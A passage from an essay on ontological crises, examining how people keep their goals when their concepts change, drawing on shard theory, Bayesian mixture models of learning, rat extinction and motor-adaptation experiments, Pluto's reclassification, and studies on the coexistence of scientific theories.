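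Perhaps people add rules rather than revise their goals because they acquire their ontology and preferences together in childhood, and become less flexible about both as they grow older. Children then grow up with a different ontology and preferences to match, which might explain some of the conflict between generations. Adults who move to another town or change jobs often transfer their loyalties to new people quite easily, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. It requires only what *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls an ontic shift, in which someone comes to believe that a particular thing exists. In an ontological shift, they start or stop believing in a whole class of things, or radically change their idea of its basic structure. A woman who makes friends in a new town already believed in friends, so we can infer little from her flexibility about how she would respond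 to a new ontology.

### Values that depend on feelings

A different suggestion is that people's most basic values concern their own feelings rather than the outside world. On this account, people want to feel loved, safe and competent, and they develop ontologies because these help them predict what will produce such feelings. Someone whose picture of the world has collapsed can therefore build another and judge how well it serves her, because the feelings she judges it by have not changed.

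The feelings may still depend on patterns in experience. An infant may have an innate drive to make its caregivers smile, which starts as a response to a simple visual pattern. Over the years, this drive grows into an elaborate sense of what being loved involves, but it may still respond to patterns, such as a partner doing things the person has learned to associate with love. The parts of her mind that detect these patterns probably have to be fairly isolated from her other knowledge. Otherwise, she could convince herself that she was loved while everyone around her was planning to kill her. The isolation would also keep most changes in her theories from affecting her feelings, unless she examined her own mind closely enough to question the assumptions these detectors rely on.

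An experiment on rats gives this account some support. Quintin Pope, who studies how people and AI systems form values, described it in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to run away from the sprayer. Then the experimenters injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

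Pope and the researcher Steve Byrnes think that the rats' brains contain an innate predictor for the taste of salt. As a rat learns about its surroundings, this predictor becomes associated with whatever in its world model tends to come before that taste. When the rat is short of salt, an innate mechanism makes those things attractive. This requires no innate knowledge of laboratory sprayers, and the rat could model the sprayer in almost any way that led it to expect the taste. A human craving for salt could survive a change of ontology for the same reason. People know salt as a taste before they know it as a white substance, and many later learn that it is sodium chloride, but the craving responds to the taste throughout.

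It is less clear that this works for being loved, which has no distinctive taste. Pope suggests that innate mechanisms could pick out even a learned emotion indirectly. For example, if people tend to be angry when hungry and when in pain, a mechanism could look for whatever accompanies both. The rat experiment does not test this conjecture.

There is also evidence that feelings are only part of what people value. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals rely partly, but not entirely, on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). People want to own a genuine historical object, or to stand where something actually happened. Suppose someone offers a woman money to exchange a letter her great-grandfather wrote for a perfect forgery, and promises a pill that will make her forget the exchange. She would feel the same about the letter afterwards, but she may well refuse the offer.

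A defender of this account can reply that the thought of the exchange feels bad now, and that this makes her refuse. That may be true, but the feeling is a response to the idea of a forgery, which she could not have without an ontology in which documents have authors and histories. So although her feelings need no translation, the things that provoke them do. The account explains why someone who adopts a new ontology still has motives, but not why she still cares about the same letter.

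### Many ontologies, with the context selecting one

In its boldest form, the view is that people use several languages at once to describe the world. These languages sometimes conflict, and the conflicts occasionally drive people mad. But no single language contains all of a person's goals, so replacing one language cannot leave every goal undefined. A paradigm shift in science, in which one theory displaces another, would be a crisis only in the language of a single subject. People would pursue goals consistently only in some areas of life.

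*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems, arguing that there is no reason to think an agent must have exactly one ontology when humans do not. It proposes asking which abstractions an agent uses in a particular piece of reasoning. A system that can predict both the movements of planets and the behaviour of people might use physics for the planets and everyday ideas about belief and desire, or something much stranger, for the people.

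The essay's example of chess shows how easily people acquire a new ontology. Someone who learns the game starts to see a piece of wood as a pawn, and its grain and weight stop mattering. If the white king goes missing, the players can use a salt cellar instead. They think of it as a king during the game and as a salt cellar again at dinner.

If people have such a repertoire of ontologies, their values are spread across it. Wanting to protect the king is part of chess, for example, and wanting a well-seasoned soup is part of cooking. A new ontology can bring its own goals instead of inheriting them from an old one. A student who takes up physics may begin to care about finding a particle she could not have thought about before, while still caring about her friends just as she did.

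*A Word to the Wise is Sufficient*, a short essay on learning, argues that selecting the right ontology from many takes very little information. The essay supposes that a normal person knows about 32,768 words, and it treats each word as a separate ontology. If all of them are equally likely, picking one takes log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits, or the answers to fifteen yes-or-no questions. English text carries about 2.3 bits per letter, so 15 bits is six or seven letters, or about one word. If some ontologies are more common than others, picking one typically takes fewer bits.

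The essay uses the number of words only as a rough guide, since words are not ontologies. But an ontology is a whole system of categories, and different systems may agree about nearly everything. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, where English has one. Suppose a bilingual friend is sorting objects by colour, and the two systems differ on only one object in a hundred. You would have to watch her sort a hundred objects, on average, to find out which system she was using.

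This is a problem for the onlooker more than for the friend, who doesn't have to infer which system she is using. She only needs a cue, such as the language somebody has just spoken to her, and a word or two can provide that. So the estimate is a plausible account of how little it takes to switch between ontologies, but it greatly understates how much evidence a researcher would need to show that someone had switched.

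The ontologies also need some connection with one another. Suppose a doctor advises a keen cook to eat less sodium. The advice comes from medicine but has to change what he does in the kitchen. He connects the two through the word "salt", taking the doctor to mean that he should use less of it. That is roughly right, but it misleads him about some ingredients. Baking soda contains a great deal of sodium, but cooks don't think of it as salt. Potassium chloride is a salt to a chemist and contains no sodium, but the cook may avoid it because the packet has "salt" on the front.

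*A Dynamic Theory of Ontology* proposes a comparable arrangement for computers. Because words have an open-ended number of senses, which change over time and vary with context, it recommends replacing a single fixed ontology with an evolving collection of formal theories, with systematic mappings to formal types of concept and to informal vocabularies of ordinary words. This is a design for databases and similar systems, so it isn't evidence about how minds work. But it shows that someone who replaces one ontology with many still needs maps between them. These maps can be partial and rough, because no single map has to translate all of an agent's goals.

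Vague goals may well be part of the reason people survive ontological crises. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that humans survive them because their sense of self is fragile and their utility functions are imperfect. The cook never had a precise idea of how salty he wanted his food to be, so the doctor's advice did not upset a precise goal. However, an agent with one ontology could also have vague goals, so people's ability to cope with new theories does not show that they have a repertoire of ontologies.

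### Shard theory

Writers often cite shard theory in support of the repertoire view. It is a hypothesis about how people, and perhaps AI systems that learn in a similar way, form their values. It holds that a person's values are a collection of learned influences on her decisions, called shards, and that each becomes active in contexts like those in which it formed. For example, a toddler who enjoys drinking juice develops a juice shard. When he sees a juice pouch, the shard inclines him toward plans that have led to juice in the past, but it has little effect at other times.

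On AXRP, Pope distinguishes two ways in which people have values. They have preferences between plans, which let them compare two and choose the better one. They also have tendencies that affect which plans they think of. Someone who wants to get her mother out of a burning building will think of calling the fire brigade but not of letting the building explode, although that would also get her mother out.

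These tendencies also affect people's predictions. Pope imagines an experiment in which researchers punish groups of beetles for breeding too quickly. People tend to expect that, over many generations, the beetles will restrain themselves for the good of the group. Pope says this prediction is wrong and reflects what people think would be appropriate for the beetles to do. If he is right, people's world models and utility functions are not cleanly separate, because some of their values are part of how they imagine what will happen. A new ontology could then change some of those values directly, without leaving any of them undefined.

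Pope also describes how one system can behave very differently in different contexts. Researchers trained a language model on text they had labelled as showing good or bad behaviour. The model learned to produce both kinds of text, and the label at the start determined which it produced. Pope thinks the brain does something similar when a shortage of salt changes how a rat behaves. If so, a context could plausibly select an ontology in the same way, and the agent would not need to learn anything new when it switched.

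But a person can have many values and only one ontology. Supporters of shard theory usually describe a person as having one world model, which all her shards use. The juice shard favours whatever the world model predicts will lead to juice. If her ontology changed, each shard would have to find its object in the new one.

The theory is also unclear about how shards combine. Its supporters often say that shards "bid" for plans, and some readers have compared this with the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of that brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating. Another structure blocks them all by default and releases whichever has the strongest signal. If shards worked like this, one would take control at a time, as one ontology does in a repertoire. But supporters also describe several shards shaping a single plan, which is closer to a blend.

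Shard theory leads to the repertoire view only if we add the assumption that different shards use different ontologies. This assumption is plausible, since a shard that formed in the kitchen probably responds to pans and flavours, not to sodium ions. But shard theory is itself hard to test. Even sympathetic readers have asked for a mathematical definition of a shard, and for a way to tell which neurons belong to which shard and whether they ever move between shards.

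### Minds without definite ontologies

Everything so far assumes that a mind sorts what it perceives into kinds of thing and then reasons about those things. In symbols,

F(x) = R(O(x))

Here x is what the mind perceives and F(x) is what it does. O is the sorting step, which expresses x in terms of an ontology, and R is the reasoning step, which uses the mind's beliefs and goals. The formula could mean only that some O and R would together reproduce the mind's behaviour. It could also mean that the mind actually carries out O and then R, so that someone who looked inside would find where O ends and R begins.

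People believe the stronger claim about themselves mainly because thinking seems that way from the inside, which is weak evidence about human brains and even weaker evidence about neural networks. In a network that recognises objects in pictures, the early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to shapes and whole objects. Once the network has recognised a table, the remaining layers may continue the same kind of filtering rather than begin a separate process of reasoning.

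A network might also divide into O and R in too many ways. If we cut after the early layers, its ontology consists of edges and the rest is reasoning, but if we cut later, its ontology consists of shapes or tables. If every cut is equally good, choosing one does not reveal the network's ontology. A theory that can describe any system in this way makes no predictions. Sceptics compare it with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, whose properties chemists kept adjusting to fit their observations when they should have asked whether it existed.

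One mathematical result seems to show that a good enough agent must have a world model. It concerns a system that stores a summary of its past observations and later combines the summary with new data to perform some task. If the system performs as well as possible on a sufficiently varied range of tasks, and stores no more than it needs, its summary must contain all the information that an ideal reasoner would extract about the state of the world. However, the proof allows learning only in the part that makes the summary, while training usually adjusts every part of a neural network. It also requires a far wider range of tasks than real training provides. Some engineers have built a separate world model into an AI system, but this doesn't show that one would emerge in a system without it.

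The usual reply is that it takes very little to have an ontology. A sensor that switches a light on at dusk distinguishes dark from bright, so it has an ontology of two categories. On this definition, every system that responds to its surroundings has an ontology, and only the complexity varies. This definition is too weak to support the argument for crises, because we can change the sensor's categories by adjusting the brightness at which it switches, without leaving any goal undefined.

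A more complicated system whose sorting and reasoning were thoroughly mixed also could not have an ontological crisis in the strict sense. Its values would be spread through the whole process leading from perception to action, so it would have no separate utility function that could fail to process its input. Further training could still change the system's behaviour in unwanted ways, and its designers would not be warned by an error message like the one that stopped the coin-collecting robot.

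The essays on Meaningness accept that people use ontologies but deny that these are definite. They describe an ontology as a tool, a way of relating to the world that makes some activity possible. What counts as an eggplant, for example, depends on what someone is doing with it. Something can be "pretty much" an eggplant, with no further fact about whether it truly is one. Shoppers and cooks treat it as an eggplant or don't, and rarely notice that they are applying a category, though others may expect them to explain themselves if the case is doubtful.

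As with carbon-14, no measurement is missing here, so this vagueness is not ordinary uncertainty and there is nothing for a probability to describe. A reader quoted in Meaningness' *Comments on “Interlude”* predicts that people trained in probability will want to treat it as uncertainty, and expects this to be a mistake. They might say, for instance, that Pluto has a low probability of being a planet and Jupiter a high one.

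If everyday categories were always vague, people never had the well-defined goals that an ontological crisis is supposed to destroy. "Diamond", for example, was vague before anyone had heard of carbon-14. Ontologies would still conflict, but in familiar ways, as when a jeweller has to explain why a laboratory-grown stone counts as a diamond.

Treating ontologies as tools also reverses the order of ontologies and goals. If a utility function needs a list of states, the ontology has to come first. If an ontology is a tool, the purpose comes first, and someone who finds a better tool keeps her original purpose. This fits a cook who wants dinner better than a chess player, who cannot want to save her king until she has the idea of a king. She may want to play some game before she has the ontology of chess, but most of her goals during the game come after it. For many human purposes, the broad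 aim probably survives a change of ontology while the specific goals have to be rebuilt.

### A repertoire, or one ontology with many levels

Someone who believes that people hold a single ontology could accept nearly all of these examples. She would say that people have one large ontology with many levels, and that they attend to whichever level suits the task. This ontology contains particles, atoms, salt and soup, together with facts about how the larger things are made of the smaller ones. On this view, a cook who ignores sodium ions has not changed his ontology, because he is only attending to a different level of it.

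The view that an agent holds a repertoire of ontologies differs from the view that it holds one only if some of the maps between the ontologies are missing or the ontologies contradict each other. Otherwise, the two views describe the same thing, and no observation could favour either.

Even in physics, connecting one level of description to another takes added assumptions. To explain heat by the motion of molecules, the standard example of one theory explaining another, physicists have to choose how to group the microscopic states and assume something about the early universe that the laws of motion do not imply. People's everyday ontologies are unlikely to connect more neatly. But a high-level model can be useful without any map to the level below. Economists' conclusions about trade would be the same whether relativity or Newton's physics was correct. Missing maps are therefore a sign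 of separate ontologies only where one ontology has consequences for another and people fail to draw them.

Suppose the cook knows that baking soda is sodium bicarbonate and would say so in a chemistry quiz. At home he has cut down on salt, as his doctor advised, but he still takes baking soda in water for indigestion. Both views can explain this. He may have one ontology and have failed to infer that baking soda adds sodium to his diet, or he may have a separate ontology for the medicine cabinet that does not include sodium.

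His behavior after a reminder is more informative. If he has one ontology, pointing out the sodium in baking soda should affect his choices wherever sodium matters, so he should soon check the labels on fizzy painkillers too. If he has a repertoire of ontologies, the reminder may work at the medicine cabinet but not in the bakery. He would keep needing cues to think about chemistry, even though he had forgotten nothing. The old way of thinking should also remain active and compete with the new one. Experiments on coexistence look for signs of this competition in how long people take to answer.

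A defender of the single ontology could still say that the cook is forgetful or has strong habits. It would be harder to say this about someone who had both descriptions in mind and could not connect them. We can ask the physics student whether her table is solid and whether it is mostly empty space. If she has one ontology with many levels, she should be able to explain how both can be true, for instance by saying that the electrons in the cup and the table repel each other, partly through quantum effects, and so keep the cup from sinking in. If she confidently accepts both descriptions but has no idea why the cup stays up, she has two ontologies and no map between them.

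## How learning a new theory changes the weights on ontologies

A student starting a course in mechanics already has a way of predicting how things move. She may think, as many people do, that throwing a ball puts a force into it, called an impetus, which keeps it going until the force runs out. In Newton's mechanics there is no such force, and a moving object keeps moving unless something slows it down. If the student has a repertoire of ontologies, she keeps the impetus ontology when she learns Newton's laws, but her studies change the weight on each ontology.

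We can write this as a mixture model, in which her overall prediction is a weighted sum:

P(y | c) = Σ P(O | c) × P(y | O, c)

Here c is the context, y is something that might happen, and O is any one of her ontologies. P(O | c) is the weight on O in context c, and P(y | O, c) is the probability she would give to y in that context if she used only O.

Suppose a runner carrying a ball at 3 metres per second lets go of it 1.25 metres above the ground. By Newton's laws, the ball keeps moving forward as it falls and lands about 1.5 metres ahead of the point of release. Someone who thinks in terms of impetus may expect it to fall straight down, because the runner carried it rather than threw it. When the student uses Newton's mechanics, she gives a probability of 0.9 rather than 1 to the ball landing ahead, because she sometimes misapplies the laws. When she uses impetus physics, she gives it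 0.3 rather than 0, because the runner might have passed some impetus to the ball. If her weights are 0.05 on Newton and 0.95 on impetus, her overall probability is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33.

The sum makes sense because both ontologies predict where the ball lands, which she can see. Her goals have no such common measure, so we can use the formula to combine her predictions but not her values.

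### Five problems in class

The teacher now has someone run past and drop a ball, and it lands ahead of the point where it was released. Newton's mechanics gave this result three times the probability that impetus physics did, so by Bayes' rule the odds on Newton triple. The odds started at 1 to 19, so after n problems of this kind they are 3ⁿ to 19.

| Problems solved | Weight on Newton in class | Weight on Newton in everyday life |
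|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes that only a fifth of the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, carries over to everyday contexts. Each problem then multiplies the everyday odds by the fifth root of 3, or about 1.25. She would need 25 problems to reach a weight of 0.93 outside the classroom.

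The choice of a fifth is arbitrary, but the smaller the fraction, the more the student has a repertoire of ontologies rather than uncertainty over them. If all the evidence carried over, the two columns would be identical, and she would only be uncertain which physics was right. If none did, she could complete a physics degree and still reason with impetus in the kitchen.

A small fraction is not necessarily a mistake. Classroom problems often leave out friction, but a box pushed across a real floor stops soon after the pushing stops, much as impetus physics predicts. Everyday life also provides little evidence against impetus. For example, when someone standing still drops a ball, both ontologies predict that it will fall straight down, so the result doesn't change their relative odds.

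### Gradual weights and sudden changes of mind

The weights alone don't determine what the student will answer, because she also needs a way of choosing between ontologies. If she samples, she picks one at random in proportion to its weight. The middle column of the table then gives her chance of using Newton's mechanics in class. In a class of 100 such students, the number using it would rise from about 5 to about 93 over the five problems.

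If she always uses the most probable ontology, she will rely on impetus until she has seen the result of the third problem, then use Newton every time. Her weight on Newton will have risen only from 0.32 to 0.59, but the switch will look like a conversion to her teacher. In everyday life, she will not switch until the fourteenth problem. A gradual change in weights can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour.

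There is some evidence that young children sample. Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, showed four- and five-year-olds a toy that lit up when a red or blue block fell into it. An experimenter counted 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones into a bag, knocked it over as if by accident, and asked which colour had set off the toy. If children always chose the more probable colour, they would all have said red. Of the 40 children, 28 (70%) did, fairly close to the 80% that sampling predicts.

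Children who meant to choose the likelier colour but sometimes slipped would also have given mixed answers. To test this explanation, the researchers varied the proportions. With 19 blocks of one colour and 1 of the other, 84% of children chose the common colour. With 15 and 5, only 60% did. Slips should have been equally frequent in both cases, so the difference favours sampling, but there were only 25 children in each group and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all the unequal mixtures, the children's answers were about four times as probable under the sampling model as under the model based on slips, which is modest support for sampling.

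Children who were asked the same question repeatedly did not always answer like samplers. Of 20 children who answered three times in a row, 16 alternated between the colours, perhaps because they took the repeated question as a hint that they had been wrong. When a week passed between questions, half the children said red all three times, as independent sampling predicts. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* applies a related idea, that each sample depends partly on the one before, to adults' judgments, choices and response times.

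A learner can also sample without changing hypotheses so often. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner who holds a single hypothesis, tends to keep it while it predicts well, and otherwise draws a new one in proportion to the current probabilities. Suppose that 5 students in a class of 100 start with Newton and 95 with impetus. When the ball lands ahead, each student's chance of keeping her ontology equals the probability of that result under it. On average, 4.5 of the Newtonians and 28.5 of the others keep theirs. The remaining 67 draw again, and 13.6% of them, or about 9, draw Newton. The class now has 13.6 Newtonians on average, which matches the weight of 0.14 in the table.

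Bonawitz and colleagues prove that this match holds in general. They also asked preschoolers and adults to predict how coloured blocks would behave, before and after seeing evidence, and found that their successive answers were consistent with the strategy. The group changes gradually even though each learner who uses the strategy changes abruptly.

This makes the repertoire view harder to test. A smooth curve for a whole class could appear even if every student held exactly one ontology at a time and replaced it outright. Those students would need to translate any goals they had stated in impetus terms. To find out whether a student keeps both ontologies, researchers have to track her across answers, and preferably across contexts.

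### Why evidence might stay in one context

Experiments on fear in rats suggest why the student's classroom learning might not carry over to the kitchen. If a tone repeatedly comes before a shock, a rat learns to freeze when it hears the tone. If the shocks then stop, the freezing fades, but it often comes back after enough time or after a single shock without a tone. Traditional models of learning treat the fading as unlearning, so they cannot explain why the fear returns.

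Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) propose in *The computational nature of memory modification* that a rat infers hidden causes of what it observes and learns separate associations for each. It predicts shocks by averaging over these causes, weighting each by the probability that it is active. This is the mixture model again, with causes in place of ontologies. When the shocks stop, the rat infers that a new cause is at work and keeps what it learned about the old one.

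The passage of time can then change the weights without new evidence. In this model, each past trial counts towards its cause in inverse proportion to how long ago it happened. Suppose the rat heard a tone with a shock 25 hours ago and one without a shock an hour ago. The trials count 1/25 and 1, so the dangerous cause has a probability of 4%. Thirty days after the harmless tone, the trials are 31 and 30 days old, so they count almost equally and the probability of the dangerous cause has risen to 49%. (Both figures ignore the possibility of a new cause.) If ontologies worked in the same way, a student who stopped doing physics problems would drift back towards impetus even if she had forgotten nothing, because she has met far more everyday situations than classroom ones.

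The rat also reserves some probability for a cause it has never met. Suppose this reserve is 0.02, and a new cause would give a probability of 0.1 to what just happened. If the known causes gave it only 0.001, the probability that a new cause is responsible becomes

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.67

If the known causes gave it 0.05, the result is only 0.04. A large surprise therefore tends to create a new memory, while a small one modifies an old memory.

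*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats by stopping shocks either abruptly or gradually. The rats first heard three tones that each ended in a shock. The next day they heard 24 tones. In the abrupt group, none of these ended in a shock. In the gradual group, five of the first fifteen did, with longer and longer gaps between the shocks. All the rats then received two shocks without a tone, and a day later the researchers played the tone again. The abrupt group froze for 54% of the tone, up from 13% at the end of the 24 tones, while the gradual group's freezing rose only from 26% to 32%. A comparison group had also received five shocks, but with shorter and shorter gaps, and its freezing rose from 23% to 56%, so the number of shocks does not explain the result. A similar experiment that waited 30 days before the test found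 a smaller difference in the same direction.

If ontologies behave like these memories, a series of small corrections may threaten a person's goals more than a startling discovery would, because the corrections change the ontology in which her goals are stated. A startling discovery would prompt her to form a new ontology and leave the old one and its goals unchanged.

Latent causes do not explain everything known about extinction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports lasting memory losses that latent-cause models do not account for. The results better fit a rival model, in which animals learn by looking back from an outcome to whatever came before it.

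### Changing a memory and changing how much it is used

People seem to manage their movements in a similar way. *Structuring the World*, a review of research on how people learn the structure of their surroundings, stresses that they are rarely told when the context has changed and have to infer it. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) modeled this process in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*. In their model, COIN (contextual inference), a person has a separate motor memory for each context, and the force she applies is the average of the forces these memories specify, weighted by the probability of each context.

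To test it, the researchers had people reach for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand to one side. After 125 reaches against this push, the handle pushed the other way for 15 reaches, which brought people's compensation for the original push nearly to zero. Then the handle kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard people pressed against it. They began to compensate for the original push again, although it was no longer there. For another group, the researchers brought back the original push for two reaches early in this last phase. The compensation returned strongly and lasted until the end of the experiment, nearly 150 reaches later. An older model without contexts predicts that it would fade quickly. Each group had only eight people, and COIN fitted the data better than the older model for six of the eight people in each.

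Heald and colleagues distinguish *proper learning*, which creates or changes a memory, from *apparent learning*, which changes how much an existing memory is used. People adapt faster to a push they have experienced before. In COIN, this is mostly because they more readily believe that the push is back, and their memory of it need not change any faster than the first time. Apparent learning resembles the way examples in a prompt change a language model's answers without changing its stored parameters. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes a rival to COIN that also allows internal changes with no immediate effect on behaviour, so the general idea does not depend on COIN being right.

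The distinction matters for the student because apparent learning alone could completely change her exam answers. If she stops mentioning impetus, she may have abandoned it, or she may have learned that exams call for Newtonian mechanics. In the second case, she might still use impetus to answer a question about a ball rolling off her kitchen table.

COIN also suggests why evidence might carry over only in part. In another experiment, 24 people learned to expect a push one way with one visual cue and the other way with a different cue. The researchers then mismatched the cues and pushes on single reaches. People's memory for a context changed most when both the cue and the push belonged to it, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did. A classroom problem about a ball in a kitchen gives the student similarly mixed evidence about which context she is in.

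However, the contexts have to be easy enough to tell apart. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* describes a model learner that confuses two similar contexts early in training and stores observations from one under the other. The errors persist through long further training. A student who made the same mistake might end up with a mixture of impetus and inertia instead of two separate ontologies.

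These experiments can show only a limited amount about ontologies, because the learner doesn't acquire a concept of a new kind of thing in either case. A rat's latent causes all concern tones and shocks, and differ only in how well tones predict shocks. Motor memories likewise differ in the direction and size of a push.

Averaging also makes more sense for forces than for theories. Someone who thinks a mug has a 70% chance of being full (6 newtons) and a 30% chance of being empty (3 newtons) might lift it with 5.1 newtons of force. This is slightly wrong either way but probably won't spill the coffee. A student who averaged after her second problem would expect the runner's ball to land about half a metre ahead, which neither theory predicts. So the models plausibly explain how weights change, but only experiments on people learning actual theories can show whether ontologies work this way.

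### Where a new ontology gets its first weight

The student in the worked example began with a weight of 0.05 on Newton's mechanics. Before she heard of it, her weight was zero, and multiplying zero by three still gives zero, however many problems she solves. She also could not have worked out how well the theory predicted the results. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, and it is the main objection to treating learning a theory as a change of weights. The experiments on children avoid this problem because the children had seen red and blue blocks before they guessed which had fallen.

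One reply is to include a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. This is part of open-minded Bayesianism, proposed by the philosopher Wenmackers and a co-author. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory in which impetus fades by itself, 0.3 to one in which it fades only when something resists the motion, and 0.1 to the catch-all. When her teacher explains Newton's mechanics, she splits the catch-all's 0.1, perhaps giving 0.05 to Newton's theory and leaving 0.05 for theories still unknown. The two old theories keep their ratio of 2 to 1.

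The new theory can then gain support from things she already knew. If she has seen a hockey puck slide a long way across ice, she can now count that as evidence for Newton's mechanics, which predicts it. But it is hard to say how probable the slide was if "something else" was true, so it is unclear how much weight the catch-all should have had by the time the teacher arrived. Wenmackers represents the catch-all by a set of probability assignments rather than a single number, so the figure of 0.1 is a simplification.

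Like the catch-all, the latent-cause model reserves some probability for new causes, and COIN always allows for a context the person has never encountered. Unlike the catch-all, these models also specify what a new cause or context predicts at first. They can do this because every new cause has the same form as the old ones. In the rat's case, it is another set of links between cues and shocks. A physicist in 1850 who reserved some probability for another theory of the familiar form, with different forces between particles, would not have reserved any for quantum mechanics.

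Another reply is that learners build new concepts out of parts they already have. *Logical word learning* models how children learn words for relatives by combining simpler relations. A child who has the concepts of parent and female can form "female parent of a parent" when she hears the word "grandmother". She did not need to list this concept in advance, because her rules for building concepts gave it some probability from the start. The paper calls learning the word's meaning "the movement of probability mass" among the possibilities.

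This only works for concepts that the available parts can express, and no combination of family relations defines a carbon atom. A learner with a richer set of parts, such as a full programming language, could express any theory that a computer can run, so no such theory would have a weight of zero. The difficulty is then finding the right combination among vastly many, and Bayes' rule does not provide a search method.

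None of the replies explains how Newton came up with his mechanics. But most people learn their theories from someone else, and whether they face an ontological crisis depends less on where the new ontology came from than on what happens to the old one. If the student's teacher introduces Newton's mechanics at a weight of 0.05, the student's old ontology, impetus, keeps nearly all of its weight, and she can still use it for any goal she stated in it. This is less reassuring if a new ontology can start at full weight.

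### Pluto

In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit of other objects. Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a dwarf planet. By then, astronomers had found many other objects beyond Neptune, including one they thought was larger than Pluto. Keeping Pluto as a planet would have made it hard to refuse the same status to some of the others.

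When astronomers voted to reclassify Pluto, they already agreed about its size and orbit and learned nothing new about it. The new ontology went from almost no weight to nearly full weight in official catalogues because people decided to use it. By contrast, a student who moves from impetus theory to Newtonian mechanics responds to evidence about where balls land. Bayes' rule could describe how a schoolchild came to believe that astronomers now used the word "planet" differently, but not how the astronomers chose the definition.

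The catch-all does not fit the case well either, because Pluto was already classed as a planet, not as "something else", before the vote removed it from that category. The idea of building concepts from parts fits much better. Astronomers already understood orbits, roundness and the clearing of a neighbourhood, and needed only a reason to combine them.

Readers of Meaningness disagree about whether that was a good reason. One reader objects to the site's description of the definition as stupid and useless, and argues that astronomers had the practical aim of keeping most existing uses of "planet" while naming new objects. Another comment compares the definition to a legal property line. The line's position may be fairly arbitrary, but its precision helps settle disputes, and the rest of the time nobody cares exactly where it runs. Similarly, people who are not cataloguing new objects can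 still call Pluto a planet. On this account, the definition has a high weight where astronomers need a common standard and a low weight elsewhere, as the repertoire view would predict.

The vote could also have affected people's goals. Suppose someone wanted space probes to visit every planet. Under the old ontology, this required a mission to Pluto, and NASA had launched one, New Horizons, seven months before the vote. The goal was still well defined under the new ontology, but it had already been achieved when Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989. New Horizons continued to Pluto and reached it in 2015. The scientists wanted to know what Pluto was like, and they could state that goal without deciding whether it was a planet.

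This change was mild, since everyone still believed in the same objects moving in the same orbits. But it was abrupt, at least in official use, and it did not change the mission's purpose. So gradual change cannot be the only reason people's goals survive a new ontology.

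## What experiments show about people who learn a new scientific theory

A physics student who has only learned when not to use the idea of impetus can give the same right answers on an ordinary exam as one who has given the idea up. Psychologists have therefore timed people as they judge whether scientific statements are true. If an old theory is still active, people should be slower and make more mistakes on statements where it contradicts the theory they learned later than on statements where the two agree. Experiments have found that earlier theories do stay active in this way, which is called coexistence.

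### Statements on which two theories disagree

The psychologist Andrew Shtulman has run many of these experiments. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements from ten subjects as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Some of the statements were about matter. Young children tend to think matter is whatever they can see or touch, and later learn that it consists of atoms. Both theories imply that rocks are composed of matter and numbers are not. But only the atomic theory implies that air is matter, and the researchers counted fire as matter only under the childhood theory.

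The students took 3.77 seconds on average when the theories conflicted and 3.32 seconds when they agreed. In all ten subjects, the students were slower and less accurate on statements on which the theories conflicted, although in two subjects the difference in speed could have been chance. The journal article that followed, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), reports a larger study with 150 undergraduates. That study found signs of conflict for 86% of the 50 concepts it covered, according to *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016).

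Coexistence requires that a person has learned the newer theory, so not all of these results are evidence of it. In the 2011 experiment, students got 50% of the disputed statements right in mechanics and 47% in evolution, no better than guessing. One of these statements was "A moving bullet loses force", which makes sense only if a bullet carries something like impetus. Many students may have believed it.

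Some disputed statements may also have been harder for other reasons. The longest delay, 0.6 seconds, was for fractions. A student who once judged fractions by the whole numbers in them might hesitate to accept that 1/13 is greater than 1/30. But one of the undisputed statements was that 12/13 is greater than 1/13, which takes less thought whatever theory someone holds, because the denominators are the same. Some of the scoring is also debatable. A student who said that fire was matter lost a point, but a chemist could defend that answer because a flame consists largely of hot gas.

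Shtulman and Valcarcel expected more conflict in topics that people understand late, such as evolution, than in those they understand early, such as fractions. They report average delays of 507 milliseconds for the late topics and 375 for the early ones. However, the times they list for each topic average 300 milliseconds for the late topics and 376 for the early ones, which reverses the order. The evidence that a delay exists is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to the age at which people learn a theory.

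### Theories and habits of words

People might be slow to agree that mushrooms are alive simply because they seldom come across the words "mushroom" and "alive" together. Word associations can mislead people even when they have no mistaken theory. Most people will accept that cows drink milk, for example, although cows drink water.

Shtulman and Legare (2020) compared the two explanations in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*. Each of 134 undergraduates judged 400 statements about life and matter. To measure word association, the researchers used a database of millions of published documents and counted how many of those that mentioned, say, oaks also contained the word "alive". To measure how well each thing fitted the childhood theory of life, they had students rate from 1 to 5 whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For matter, the students rated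 whether they could see, feel and lift each thing.

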